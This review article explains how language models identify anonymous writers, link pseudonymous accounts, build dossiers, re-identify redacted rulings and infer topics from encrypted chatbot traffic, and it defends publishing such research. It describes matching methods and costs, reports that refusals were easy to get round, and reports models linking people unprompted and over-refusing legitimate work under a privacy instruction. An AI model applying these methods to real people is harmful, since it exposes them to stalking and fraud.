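The models' ratings of how familiar they were with a name predicted correct identification better than how much the person had posted. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated as very familiar and none of those by people it rated as unknown.

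The models' confidence was also a good guide to whether they were right. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 was correct 27% of the time. If an investigator ignored every answer given with less than 25% confidence, a quarter of the answers would remain, and 87% of those would be right. This would keep about four fifths of the correct answers, whereas the 2012 program lost half of its correct answers to reach similar precision.

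Short texts remained harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, with about 30 stories in each group. Some of the researchers and two students also contributed private reviews. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write. Its performance also varied by subject. On Reddit, it identified who wrote 79% of comments in a C++ programming forum and 13% in an anthropology forum, perhaps because AI companies train their models on more programming discussions.

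### Style and subject

It is often unclear how much of this identification relies on style. Opus 5.5 tried to name an author of each of 34 recent language-technology papers. It succeeded for 12% of the papers from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Keywords and abstracts contain little of a person's style, but they show what the person works on. In Gloire and Mitra's study, the model also did much better when the other four candidates came from unrelated fields.

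Reviews contain similar clues. Of 1,559 published journal reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable 5.2 correctly identified 80% of those reviewers, compared with 17% of the others. Reviewers can avoid such citations, but they can't hide every sign of their expertise. Fable 5.2's explanations mentioned earlier research and technical reasoning more often when its answer was right, and the review's layout more often when it was wrong.

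Older methods based on style still work well in some settings. In 2024 Weihang Huang and colleagues adapted a copy of GPT-2 to each candidate's writing and attributed an unsigned text to the candidate whose copy had the lowest perplexity on it. *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025), a review of the field, reports that this method beat the best earlier results on one standard blog collection, while simple counts of short sequences in the text did better on a news collection.

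An attacker can also match facts about a person's life between accounts without analyzing style, as *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes.

### Disguising a style by hand

In 2012, writing differently seemed the simplest defence against the analysis of style. Brennan and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk and included the 45 who followed the instructions well enough. Each participant submitted at least 6,500 words of formal writing, then wrote two new passages, one to hide their style and one to imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The task took about an hour, and none of the participants had special training.

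Three stylometry programs were tested on picking a text's author from 5 to 40 candidates. Their accuracy was over 95% at best, but it fell to about the level of random guessing when writers disguised their style. The program that used the most measurements, 557, stayed somewhat above that level. Imitating McCarthy worked even better against some of the programs, which attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him.

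People mostly disguised their style by writing more simply, with shorter sentences and words. Small changes can be enough to hide an author's style. Earlier researchers had calculated that changing 14 words per thousand would make the disputed Federalist Papers look like Hamilton's work, although they altered word counts rather than rewriting the essays.

The experiment probably overstated how well disguise works. Participants described their neighbourhood in the disguised passage, while their earlier writing was essays and reports, so some of the drop in accuracy may have come from the change of subject. A comparison group that wrote about their neighbourhood without disguising their style would have shown how much. Wang, Juola and Riddell repeated the study in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) and reached the same overall conclusion, but found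 that the lack of such a group had made the defences look stronger than they were.

Disguising a writing style is also harder over many posts than in one passage. Someone who posts every week for years has to avoid their own habits each time, and an attacker can combine everything posted under one name.

### Rewriting by machine

A program could disguise a writer's style automatically. In 2012 the available method was to translate a text into another language and back. Brennan and colleagues tried German, Japanese and both in turn. With one intermediate language, the accuracy of author identification generally fell from about 65% to 50% for two of the programs tested and from 85% to 75% for the third. The translations often damaged the meaning. In McCarthy's novel *The Road*, a line about how the things you put into your head stay there forever came back as "You are dead, that there always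 is set". Simple sentences kept their meaning, but often changed so little that the writer's style was barely hidden.

Language models rewrite much more fluently. Desai and colleagues had one rewrite texts to make the author's style harder to recognise without changing the content, then had Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon try to identify the authors.

| Texts | Identified before rewriting | Identified after rewriting |
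|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41% | 15–16% |
| Published peer reviews | 21–24% | 15% |
| Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Reddit comments, Gemini 4 Argon | 10% | 7% |

Rewriting prevented more than 60% of the identifications for private reviews, but only about a third for stories and research papers. Wang and Luo likewise found that reviews could still be linked to the reviewer's own paper after a model had rewritten them to suppress style. A rewrite that keeps all of a text's content also keeps the identifying clues in that content, and removing those clues changes the message.

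More elaborate rewriting has not clearly done better. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) tested whether moving each text towards the average style of a group of similar writers would hide individuals. Nearly all the rewriting methods left a similar risk of identification on two collections, one from an online course and one from a question-and-answer site. Most tests examine one text at a time, but *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) addresses the harder case in which an attacker pools everything one account has posted.

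Machine rewriting leaves traces of its own. In a sample that Desai and colleagues tested, Fable 5.2 recognised machine-written prose in 81% of the texts that combined a person's ideas with a model's wording, and it never labelled fully human prose as machine-written. Some of the machine edits were very light, so the detection rate would probably be higher for texts that a model had rewritten throughout. The best models could also name the company at least 98% of the time when a text was written entirely by a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

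The traces a model leaves when it rewrites a text do not identify the author, but they can affect how readers treat the text. A public agency already suspicious of machine-written comments may ignore a genuine complaint that a model has rewritten, and a conference that bans AI-written reviews may reject one whose author used a model only to stay anonymous.

### Whether models help or harm anonymous writers

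The best evidence that models help writers stay anonymous comes from texts that models write entirely themselves. The detection program Pangram classified 770 of the 1,559 published reviews as AI-generated, and the models identified the reviewers of only 1–4% of these. If many people have models write for them, their texts will contain fewer of their personal habits. But reviewers who rely on AI may be less well known, and their reviews may contain less of their own expertise, so the low rate doesn't show how well a model would disguise a prominent specialist's opinions.

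Imitation could also help anonymous writers, because an accused author could argue that somebody had forged their style. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. The model attributed at least one imitation to its target for 45% of the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and had already identified from their real comments. An attacker can use the same ability to frame an innocent person. Desai and colleagues did not test whether the imitations would fool human readers.

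Identifying anonymous writers has become easier and needs less preparation. The 2012 program needed signed samples from every candidate, and a good match usually required further investigation. Now anyone with access to a strong model can ask who wrote a single paragraph, and Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused fewer than 2% of such requests. Attackers can also use old texts, and rewriting protects only what a person has not yet published. The ICML reviewers wrote in 2020, when no one could have identified them this way, and cannot change their reviews now. Deleting public writing doesn't help against models that have already learned from it.

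On balance, the models tested so far weaken stylistic anonymity more than they strengthen it, at least for people who have published a lot under a name or a long-standing username. People who have written little in public are still hard for a stranger with a chatbot to identify from style alone, but an employer with a hundred suspects could identify them by comparing the anonymous text with everyone's email.

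## Pseudonymous accounts and what their posts reveal

Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, let people post under invented usernames. These accounts are pseudonymous rather than fully anonymous, because readers can link all the posts made under the same name. Over several years the posts may mention a home town, a job, an illness and a child's school. Someone who reads them all and follows up these details can often identify the owner, even if the owner's writing style is unremarkable.

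Most owners of pseudonymous accounts had little reason to worry, because nobody would spend hours investigating a stranger who complained about a landlord. US law calls this protection practical obscurity. The facts are public, or anyone could infer them from public sources, but collecting them takes so much labour that they stay private in practice. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a European ruling based on a similar idea. In 2014 the EU's highest court ordered Google to stop listing a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt, because a search engine can interfere with privacy by gathering facts even when each one is public.

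### The Netflix Prize attack

A few facts can identify a person. Suppose that one in 100 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States lives in the same city as an account's owner, one in 500 has the same job and one in 1,000 has the same hobby. If these facts are independent, only one person in 50 million shares all three, which leaves about seven people. Knowing a school the owner went to or a conference they attended would probably be enough to identify them. In practice, such facts tend to be related, since people move to cities for their jobs, so the shortlist is usually longer.

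The best-known early warning came from the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix published a large set of its customers' ratings for the competition and replaced their names with numbers. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that anyone who knew a few of a customer's ratings and their approximate dates could usually find that customer's record. They linked some records to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method gave more weight to rarely rated films, because far fewer people have seen a particular obscure documentary than a blockbuster.

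In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on random samples of 1,000 Netflix customers. They took a few of each customer's ratings, changed about half of them by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. The 2008 method found the right customer 98% of the time from eight of these ratings and 56–60% of the time from two, depending on its settings. GPT-5, with only general instructions, found the customer from two ratings 79% of the time, while Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time.

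The 2008 attack needed structured data. Netflix and IMDb both listed a film, a rating and a date for each entry, so a program could compare them directly. Forum comments don't separate this information into fields. "We saw it the week we moved to Leeds" contains a place and an approximate date, but until recently a person had to read the sentence to find them.

The search histories that AOL published in 2006 without users' names had the same problem. Ko and colleagues chose 40 in which the same places, jobs or interests kept coming up, and had a Gemini agent with web access try to identify the people. It named ten whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because they had picked promising histories, this result does not show what share of AOL users could be identified.

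### How to test without exposing anyone

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether language models can do this reading at scale. They needed accounts whose owners they knew, but identifying the owner of a truly pseudonymous account would expose that person, so they used two substitutes.

One set of accounts belonged to Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, which gave their real names and careers. The researchers removed the link and anything else that would lead straight to the owner in a web search, such as a personal website or a username on another site. They kept less direct details, including employers, universities, home cities and colleagues' names. The task was to find the LinkedIn page each account had linked to.

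The other substitute was to split one Reddit account in two and treat the halves as different people. In one version the halves came from different film forums, and in the other from periods at least a year apart. The program had to recognise that the halves belonged together, and researchers could check its answers without learning who the person was.

In the large tests, a language model summarised what each account's posts revealed, and a search program picked out the accounts with the most similar summaries. Another model then chose the likeliest match or declined to answer, and the researchers ranked the answers by confidence.

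This method relies mainly on what people mention. Researchers who study writing style usually try to remove the effect of shared subject matter, but Lermen and colleagues used it as their main evidence. In the test with the year's gap, the models compared lists of personal traits instead of the original comments, so most of the owner's wording was gone. Style can still help, particularly with prolific writers. *Frontier models need only one text* found that the strongest models can recognise such writers' comments from a single text.

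### Results

In the simplest experiment, an AI agent received a description of a Hacker News user and could search the web for the person's name. It correctly identified 226 of 338 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. It declined to answer for nearly all the rest.

It did less well on two small groups of Reddit users. Among 25 people who posted in academic forums, it identified 13 and gave five wrong answers. Among 36 people who had asked for advice on their software careers, it identified nine and gave one wrong answer. The career posts often discussed common problems without mentioning an employer or project, which probably made their writers harder to tell apart.

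In the larger tests, the program searched a fixed set of accounts. The table shows recall, the share of owners whose account the program found, when the researchers set the confidence threshold so that 99% or 90% of the program's answers were right. The earlier method is an adaptation of the Netflix attack.

| Test | Accounts searched | Earlier method, 99% precision | Language models, 99% precision | Language models, 90% precision |
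|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn page to Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Reddit account split by date | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |
| Reddit account split by film forum | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |

In the LinkedIn test, 45.1% is about 445 of 987 people, with four or five wrong answers.

The film test was much harder because the program received little except opinions about films. On average, the two halves of an account had only 2.5 films in common, and nearly half the accounts had only one. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for accounts with one shared film and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

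The comparison with the earlier method somewhat overstates the advantage of language models. For the accounts split by date, the earlier method knew only which forums each half had posted in, while the models could use everything the person had written. The film test was fairer because both methods started from the same list of reviews. The models still had an advantage there, but it applied to few people.

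Searching more accounts lowered recall fairly slowly. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 90% with ten accounts to 68% with 1,000 and about 55% with 89,000. The researchers' fitted trend line drops about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in accounts. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million accounts and 27% with a hundred million, though nobody has tested the method at that scale.

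The only people in the study who had expected anonymity were scientists whom Anthropic had interviewed about their use of AI. Anthropic published 125 transcripts after removing some identifying details, and Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, then matched six of 24 to published research. Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on 33 transcripts in which the scientists discussed their past work, and it named 11 people. The researchers rejected two of these matches because details in the transcripts contradicted them. They judged the other nine to be right but had no list of real names to check them against.

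### When most accounts have no match

In all these tests, the person the program was looking for could be found. That may not be true when an attacker starts from an arbitrary account, because its owner may have no public profile or may have kept every useful detail out of the posts. Any answer the program gives for such an account will be wrong, which lowers its precision.

Let π be the share of accounts that have a match. For accounts with a match, let T be the share for which the program gives the right name and W the share for which it gives a wrong one. For accounts without a match, let U be the share for which it gives any name. Then

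precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)U).

In the Hacker News experiment, T was 67% and W was 7.4%. Suppose that an attacker runs the same agent on 1,000 accounts, of which only 100 have a match, and that U is also 7.4%. The agent gets 67 of the 100 right and seven wrong, and gives wrong names for another 67 of the 900. Precision falls from 90% to

67 / (67 + 7 + 67) ≈ 48%.

The assumed value of U could be too high, because an agent that finds nobody suitable may decline to answer more often. It could also be too low. Accounts without a match are most like the 112 Hacker News accounts whose owners the agent failed to identify, and the agent gave a wrong name for 25 of those (22%). If U is 22%, precision is about 24%. Each wrong answer also attributes posts to a real person who didn't write them.

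Lermen and colleagues derived the same formula and applied it to the Reddit accounts split by date, after adding 5,000 accounts that had no match. They used simpler versions of their method because the full version ranks answers against one another and would have needed many more runs. An attacker can compensate for having few true matches by acting only on the most confident answers. Lermen and colleagues calculated that, at 90% precision, the program would still find at least 9% of the people who could be found if only one account in 10,000 had a match.

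That last figure is much less certain than it looks. When only one account in 10,000 has a match, 90% precision means the program can give a wrong name to only about one in a million accounts without a match, and a sample of 5,000 is far too small to measure such a low rate. Even if the program made no mistakes on all 5,000, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%. The same error rate would do little harm if one account in ten had a match. The result is therefore good evidence that a cautious attacker can succeed when one account in ten has a match, but weak evidence about what happens when one in 10,000 does.

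The researchers argue that their choice of accounts inflates recall but should not affect how often the program is wrong, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more wildly about ordinary people. This depends on the model's confidence being equally reliable for both groups. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found that the reliability of reported confidence varies a great deal between models. Six of their set-ups were right 89–97% of the time when they reported high or very high confidence. One of Google's models was right 97% of the time at very high confidence but only 44% at high confidence.

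### How often ordinary people can be found

Wen and Li also searched all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, most of them with people outside science. After several rounds of checking, 43 matches remained, or 3.4% of the interviews. They then had a model write 822 invented interviews based on real people who had taken questions on Reddit under their own names and had web pages about themselves. The best models named 47–48% of these people.

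Differences between the people studied probably explain much of the gap. Someone who invites questions from strangers and runs a website is easier to find than an office worker who once agreed to an interview. But Wen and Li searched the real interviews with a smaller model, and without a list of names they could not count the matches it missed.

Ordinary chat logs seem to reveal less still. Ko and colleagues selected 30 conversations that touched on private matters from 1,916 ChatGPT conversations in their own research group, then masked the names, email addresses and file paths. An agent identified one person by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of events. The researchers could confirm the name because at most 12 people could have written the conversations. The agent could not link most of the other conversations to an individual.

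Some identifications may come from the model's memory rather than its searches. Without web access, three of Wen and Li's models still named 15–28% of the people behind the invented interviews. Lermen and colleagues suspect that Reddit and Hacker News are in most models' training data, but they note that longer reasoning substantially improved the results, which memory alone would not explain.

### From personal details to whole profiles

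A program can learn a lot about an account's owner without finding their name. In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer people's location, occupation and income from clues in their posts. Du, Li and colleagues later built a system, described in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, that automatically collects such details from pseudonymous accounts. It got 85–92% of the details right, according to Lermen and colleagues, but people still had to search LinkedIn by hand to identify the owners.

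The personal details in a pseudonymous account's posts can be harmful even if they don't reveal the owner's name. A fraudster who knows that the account belongs to a nurse in Portland with a sick parent can write the owner a convincing message.

In December 2026, Paleka and colleagues reversed the problem with an agent that started with a consenting volunteer's name and wrote a dossier using only sources that anyone can query online. The dossiers contained conclusions that the volunteers had never published. In one, the agent worked out a home address from the name of the family's email domain. In another, it found that the dates of two relationships overlapped, and the volunteer confirmed an affair that had seemed well hidden.

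According to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), an article about the study in the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, 89 volunteers read their dossiers in full and rated their accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, but 97% found at least one mistake. The agent listed one family's cat, which had a Facebook account, as the volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused a participant of exaggerating their achievements, which could have damaged the person's career. Readers may well believe a false statement when the thousands of words around it are mostly true.

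### Lower cost or greater ability

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mostly make deanonymization cheaper. A skilled investigator would recognise the same signals in the same posts, but the researchers' agent cost between $1 and $4 per person.

They estimated that the same work would take an investigator hours, but did not measure it. Paleka and colleagues compared three professional investigators with the agent on a related task, researching a named person. Both answered 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators scored 55% at an average cost of $284 per volunteer, and 爱范儿 reports that the agent reached the same score for $16. With a budget of about $70, the agent scored 78%.

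That higher score suggests the agent can do more than save money. But the investigators worked for only about four hours on each person, and they could not make phone calls or visit anyone. With more time, they might have caught up, and seven volunteers are too few for a precise comparison.

The drop in cost matters most to people whom nobody would have paid to investigate. Investigating 10,000 accounts would cost $40,000 at $4 each, compared with $2.84 million at the investigators' average of $284. A government or company might pay $40,000 to identify its critics, and a stalker interested in one account would pay a few dollars.

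### Why the researchers published

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that publishing such a study could encourage people to misuse the technique. They argue that anyone moderately skilled can already do the same with public models, and that future models will let almost anyone do it. Users, websites and AI companies can respond only if they know about the risk, and a warning is more useful while the attack still takes some effort.

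They did not run the method on truly pseudonymous Reddit or Hacker News accounts, and they withheld the agent, the code and the processed data. Paleka and colleagues also withheld their agent. Wen and Li did not publish their invented interviews, and they reported the matches they found in the real interviews to Anthropic.

The benefit of publishing the warning depends on whether anybody acts on it. Publication gave websites a reason to restrict access to old posts, but it could not protect posts that other people had already copied.

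### Limits on bulk access

Lermen and colleagues consider restricting access to user data the most effective short-term protection. A website can limit how many posts a program may download, detect automated copying and stop offering its whole archive as a file. These measures would hamper an attacker who wants to compare thousands of accounts, because the attacker must first collect their posts.

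These limits do much less to protect one targeted person, because an agent that reads a single account and runs a few dozen searches behaves much like an interested reader. They also come late for sites that have been open for years. The Reddit comments in the study came from archives that anyone could download, and a site cannot recall such copies. Tighter limits would also obstruct researchers and others who use the same data for harmless purposes.

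### Refusals by language models

AI companies can train models to refuse requests to identify someone, and can monitor how customers use the models. The models refused in some of Lermen and colleagues' tests, but the researchers found the refusals easy to get round. Monitoring is difficult because each step of identifying someone, such as summarising a profile or comparing two descriptions, looks like an ordinary task. Neither measure applies to models that people download and run themselves, which included two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's tests.

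Models may also identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables that had one person in common and asked for a routine business analysis. Claude 4.5 linked the person across the tables in 77% of these tasks, compared with 13% for GPT-5. Refusing only explicit requests to identify people would not prevent this.

An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude 4.5's rate of linking a named target from 98% to 3%, but the share of tasks the model completed fell from 99% to 45% because it began to refuse legitimate work. The instruction reduced GPT-5's linking rate from 85% to 2%, and its task completion rate fell only from 87% to 82%.

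Such an instruction also affects what a model reports more than what it finds out. On 143 of Wen and Li's interviews, it reduced the average rate of correct identification from 75% to 22%. But when models declined to give a name, the name had already turned up in their search results 37% of the time, and they still described the person in detail 58% of the time, sometimes closely enough for a reader to find the person with one search. A company that checks only the final answers would miss much of this.

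### What users disclose

Users have the most control over what they post. Lermen and colleagues suggest that people ask whether a team of clever investigators could identify them from their posts and, if so, assume that a language model can too. A city, a job, a conference and a hobby can together identify someone even though thousands of people share each one.

The film test suggests that posting less under one name helps protect a pseudonym, since recall was about fifteen times as high for people with ten or more films in common as for people with one. Keeping different subjects in separate accounts should help for the same reason, as long as the accounts do not mention the same personal facts. Even rewriting the posts by machine would leave those facts in place.

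Removing names and other obvious identifiers is not enough to keep a person anonymous. When Wen and Li masked the names in their 143 interviews, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them, because the clues were in ordinary descriptions of the person's work. Replacing real facts with plausible invented ones worked better, reducing the average success rate from 75% to 34%, though some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

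One volunteer in Paleka and colleagues' study planted false details online, including a wrong birth year and home town, and thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. According to 爱范儿, the agent reported that the volunteer seemed to be deliberately obscuring the facts. The invented girlfriend was the only decoy that had any effect, and it made the agent use an extra 5% of its budget.

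## Redacted documents and encrypted chats

Redaction hides chosen words in an otherwise public document, and encryption hides a whole message from everyone except the sender and the recipient. Both rely on outsiders being unable to work out the hidden text from its length and the surrounding text.

In the sentence "She put the kettle on and made a pot of ____", most readers would guess tea or coffee, and would choose tea if they could see that the gap had room for only three letters. In "The letter came from Mrs ____", the other words give almost no help, though a short gap still rules out long surnames.

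### Anonymised court rulings

Swiss courts publish rulings with people's names removed, so the public can see how judges decide cases without learning who the parties were. The rulings still describe what happened, and newspapers may have covered the same cases. Over about a decade, Switzerland registered at least 18 requests for name changes after somebody re-identified a convicted person.

Some of this was possible without language models. Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* describes a University of Zurich project that collected all 122,218 Supreme Court decisions available online from 2000 to 2018 and used data mining to de-anonymize them. The project matched drug names in the rulings with public records and mainly exposed companies.

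Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023), in *Anonymity at Risk?*, tested whether language models could name the people in anonymized court rulings. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which knows the real names, checked the models' guesses. From 7,673 rulings issued in 2019, the models re-identified one person. Most of their other answers were words already in the ruling or were not names.

This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited. The two models that found the person had only 561 million parameters each. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was tested on only 50 of the rulings and kept replying that the person was not in the text, possibly because OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy. Nobody knew how many of the rulings contained enough information to identify anyone.

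The researchers therefore found seven rulings whose subjects they could identify by hand from newspaper reports. No model could name any of the seven people unaided. When a search program supplied passages from a collection of about 1,700 articles, GPT-4 got at least part of the name right in five cases, and the full name in one. It failed on the two cases the researchers had found easiest. The researchers had put a great deal of work into collecting the articles, and the collection already included the relevant ones.

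Models did much better with well-known people. With the names hidden in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies, at least one of GPT-4's five guesses matched part of the right name 71% of the time. The models' training data probably included text about these people, but is much less likely to include text about an ordinary party to a lawsuit.

### Later tests of hidden names

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tried to restore the hidden words in 127 rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. Their models recovered none of the direct identifiers, such as names, from the redacted ruling alone. When the larger model could also search related legal documents and some machine-written articles, it recovered 6% of these identifiers exactly. The smaller model recovered 29% when the search collection included the original ruling,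 but an attacker with the original would not need a model to restore the hidden words.

In another test, a program had to pick the right person from a list of 127 names. Even before any model had filled in the gaps, the right name was among its first ten choices for 28% of the rulings, compared with 8% for random choice. Filling in the gaps with the help of related documents raised this to only 32–33%. The rest of the ruling evidently helps narrow a short list, although it rarely reveals the name itself. Both models were small by current standards, and their training data may have included the original rulings, which would inflate the results.

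Redaction did much worse on Wen and Li's interviews, whose subjects had web pages that the models could search for. Hiding the names changed only 0.42% of the characters and lowered the models' average success at identifying people from 75% to 62%. The researchers then trained a small model to find the passages that attackers had relied on, such as a job description combined with a project and a period of time. Removing those passages, 2.6% of the text, reduced the average to 35%, though the best attacker still identified 56% of the people.

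These figures do not apply to court rulings, because the researchers chose interviews that at least one model had already identified, and most defendants have a smaller public presence than the interviewees. But they show that the Swiss result depended on the tools available then. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) still cited the Swiss result as evidence that the risk was low for well-anonymised rulings. No published study seems to have repeated the Swiss test with a 2026 model that can search the web.

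Courts are publishing more rulings. In 2021 barely one per cent of German rulings were public, according to Nyffenegger and colleagues. The German industry association Bitkom (2026) reports that Bavaria began a project in May 2026 to anonymise and publish 50,000 rulings over the coming years with the help of an AI tool, and that central offices at its higher regional courts check the results.

### What the size of a black box reveals

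Some redactions can be undone without guessing, because the name under the black box is still in the PDF and a reader can copy it. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, tested 11 redaction tools and found two that left the text in the file. They also found 6,541 names in US court documents that were still readable under the boxes.

Even when a redaction tool deletes the text, the gap is usually as wide as the deleted text. In most fonts an "m" is much wider than an "l", so the width rules out most words but usually leaves more than one. For example, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" all have the same width in Times New Roman. Microsoft Word's PDF export reveals more, because it shifts letters by distances too small to see, and the shifts after a hidden word can depend on that word.

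Bland and colleagues measured this leak by simulating redactions of surnames in newspaper text. They weighted each surname by its frequency among registered voters in three US states, which gave 13.1 bits of entropy before any leak. The table assumes 10-point type and a reader who knows the font and software, and knows that the missing word is a surname.

| Font and layout | Bits revealed about the surname | First guess correct |
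|---|---|---|
| Courier, all letters equally wide | 2.7 | not reported |
| Times New Roman, no shifts | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, no shifts | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

By the measure used for passwords, a secret that can be guessed on the first try 81% of the time has about 0.3 effective bits (log₂(1 / 0.81)).

Real documents held up much better. Bland and colleagues checked 769 vulnerable redactions of names in US government documents against a list of seven million possible first names, surnames and variations. Only three redactions matched exactly one name, and more than half matched none, probably because the hidden name was in a form not on the list. The median redaction in the larger collection left 494 candidates.

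The width of a gap therefore mostly shows which names are impossible. This helps a great deal if the reader already has a short list, such as the members of Congress or the employees of one company, but very little if the missing person could be anyone. The researchers did not use language models, judging those available in 2022 too imprecise to predict the hidden words.

### What redaction guidance says

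The safest and simplest method, which the US National Security Agency recommends, is to replace the sensitive words in the original document with meaningless text before creating the PDF. The final file then contains neither the sensitive words nor a gap of their size.

If the law forbids changing the original, Bland and colleagues recommend blacking out the whole line, or at least enough neighbouring words to make the name hard to work out. Where that is also impossible, they suggest giving the gap a fixed width and removing the tiny shifts. Converting the page to an image only reduces the leak. In a small test with 12-point Times New Roman, it cut the information the width revealed from about 11 bits to about 8. It also makes the document unsearchable unless somebody runs text recognition on it.

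Redacting part of a document doesn't hide clues in the rest of the text. Wen and Li conclude that anonymisers should look for combinations of facts that identify someone, not only names. Nyffenegger and colleagues urge courts to try re-identifying people before publishing, much as companies hire testers to break into their systems. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has a program that suggests what to hide, and people make the final decision. An earlier project raised the share of sensitive terms the program catches from 83% to 93%.

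A court cannot calculate in advance how safe an anonymised ruling is from re-identification. For a table of data, a statistician can check that nobody could narrow any record down to fewer than, say, ten people, a standard called k-anonymity. FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg (2025) notes in slides on court anonymisation that this check requires knowing the full data and what an attacker knows, so it does not work for ordinary prose. A ruling that was safe in 2019 may also no longer be safe. *Zwischen Schutz und Scheinanonymität* ("Between protection and sham anonymity"), by Husi-Stämpfli and Gubser (2026) in the Swiss law journal AJP, argues that courts and other publishers must keep reassessing how much effort re-identification takes.

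### Why encrypted messages show their length

Encryption hides every word, so there is no surrounding text to guess from. Chatbot conversations are encrypted with TLS, the standard that protects most web traffic. The user's device and the server agree on a random key, which a cipher uses to scramble each message. A language model cannot predict the key because every key is equally likely, as with a passphrase rolled on dice. None of the research below weakened the cipher.

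But the usual ciphers do not hide how long a message is:

length of encrypted message = length of original + a constant.

The length of a long encrypted email reveals little about its contents. Chatbots, however, usually send a reply one token at a time as they write it. If each token travels separately, an internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network can see the length of each token in order without reading any of them.

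The lengths alone leave many possibilities. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter noun followed by a five-letter one. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which gives about 796,000 sentences. A language model can rank these by likelihood and use its guess at one sentence to help guess the next.

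### Exact words and topics

Weiss and colleagues trained a model on replies from GPT-4 and tested it on 10,000 other replies. They compared each reconstruction with the original using a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical meaning, and counted reconstructions that scored above 0.5 as having the right topic.

| Part of the reply | Right topic (score above 0.5) | Very close (score above 0.9) | Every character right |
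|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence, roughly | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| First three | 34.6% | 9.7% | 0.1% |
| First ten | 37.5% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Whole reply | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The paper's headline figures, 55% for topics and 29% for accurate reconstruction, apply to the first sentence of a reply. The model rarely recovers exact wording after that, so the evidence is much stronger for recovering a topic than a conversation. The standard for matching a topic is also loose. One reconstruction counted as successful changed a sentence about alcohol and liver function into one about alcohol and sleep. But even a rough topic can be sensitive, and the model perfectly recovered the opening of a reply about symptoms of depression in young adults.

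First sentences were easiest to reconstruct because chatbots often start with the same stock phrases. A model trained on ordinary web pages instead of GPT-4's replies found the right topic only 5% of the time. The leak therefore came largely from the predictability of the chatbot's writing, not the user's. The user's message is harder to reconstruct because it is sent all at once, though the reply often repeats the question.

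On live traffic, the method identified the topic of 18–53% of first sentences, depending on the service and time of day. The lowest figure came from OpenAI's service for developers, which sent tokens in pairs. Of the 16 services the researchers examined, 11 were vulnerable and three others may have been. All the tests used English.

### Detecting one subject

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, November 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, tested whether an observer could tell if an encrypted conversation was about one chosen subject, without trying to recover any words. The researchers sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. The detector used only the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

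The score combined precision and recall, with 100% for a perfect detector and about 50% for random guessing. It was above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest was 71%, for one of Amazon's models. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. Sending several tokens together did not always prevent detection, as the score was still about 99% for two Alibaba models that did so.

In practice, very few conversations would be about the chosen subject, so the researchers projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For 17 models, the detector could still find 5–20% of the relevant conversations with 100% precision.

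As with the similar projection for pseudonymous accounts, the test was too small to measure such rare errors. For several models, precision fell from 100% to 10.5% when the detector had to find half of the relevant conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test questions would cause exactly that drop. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution, noting that real traffic is more varied than their test but that longer conversations, or several from the same user, could make detection easier.

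### How much padding helps

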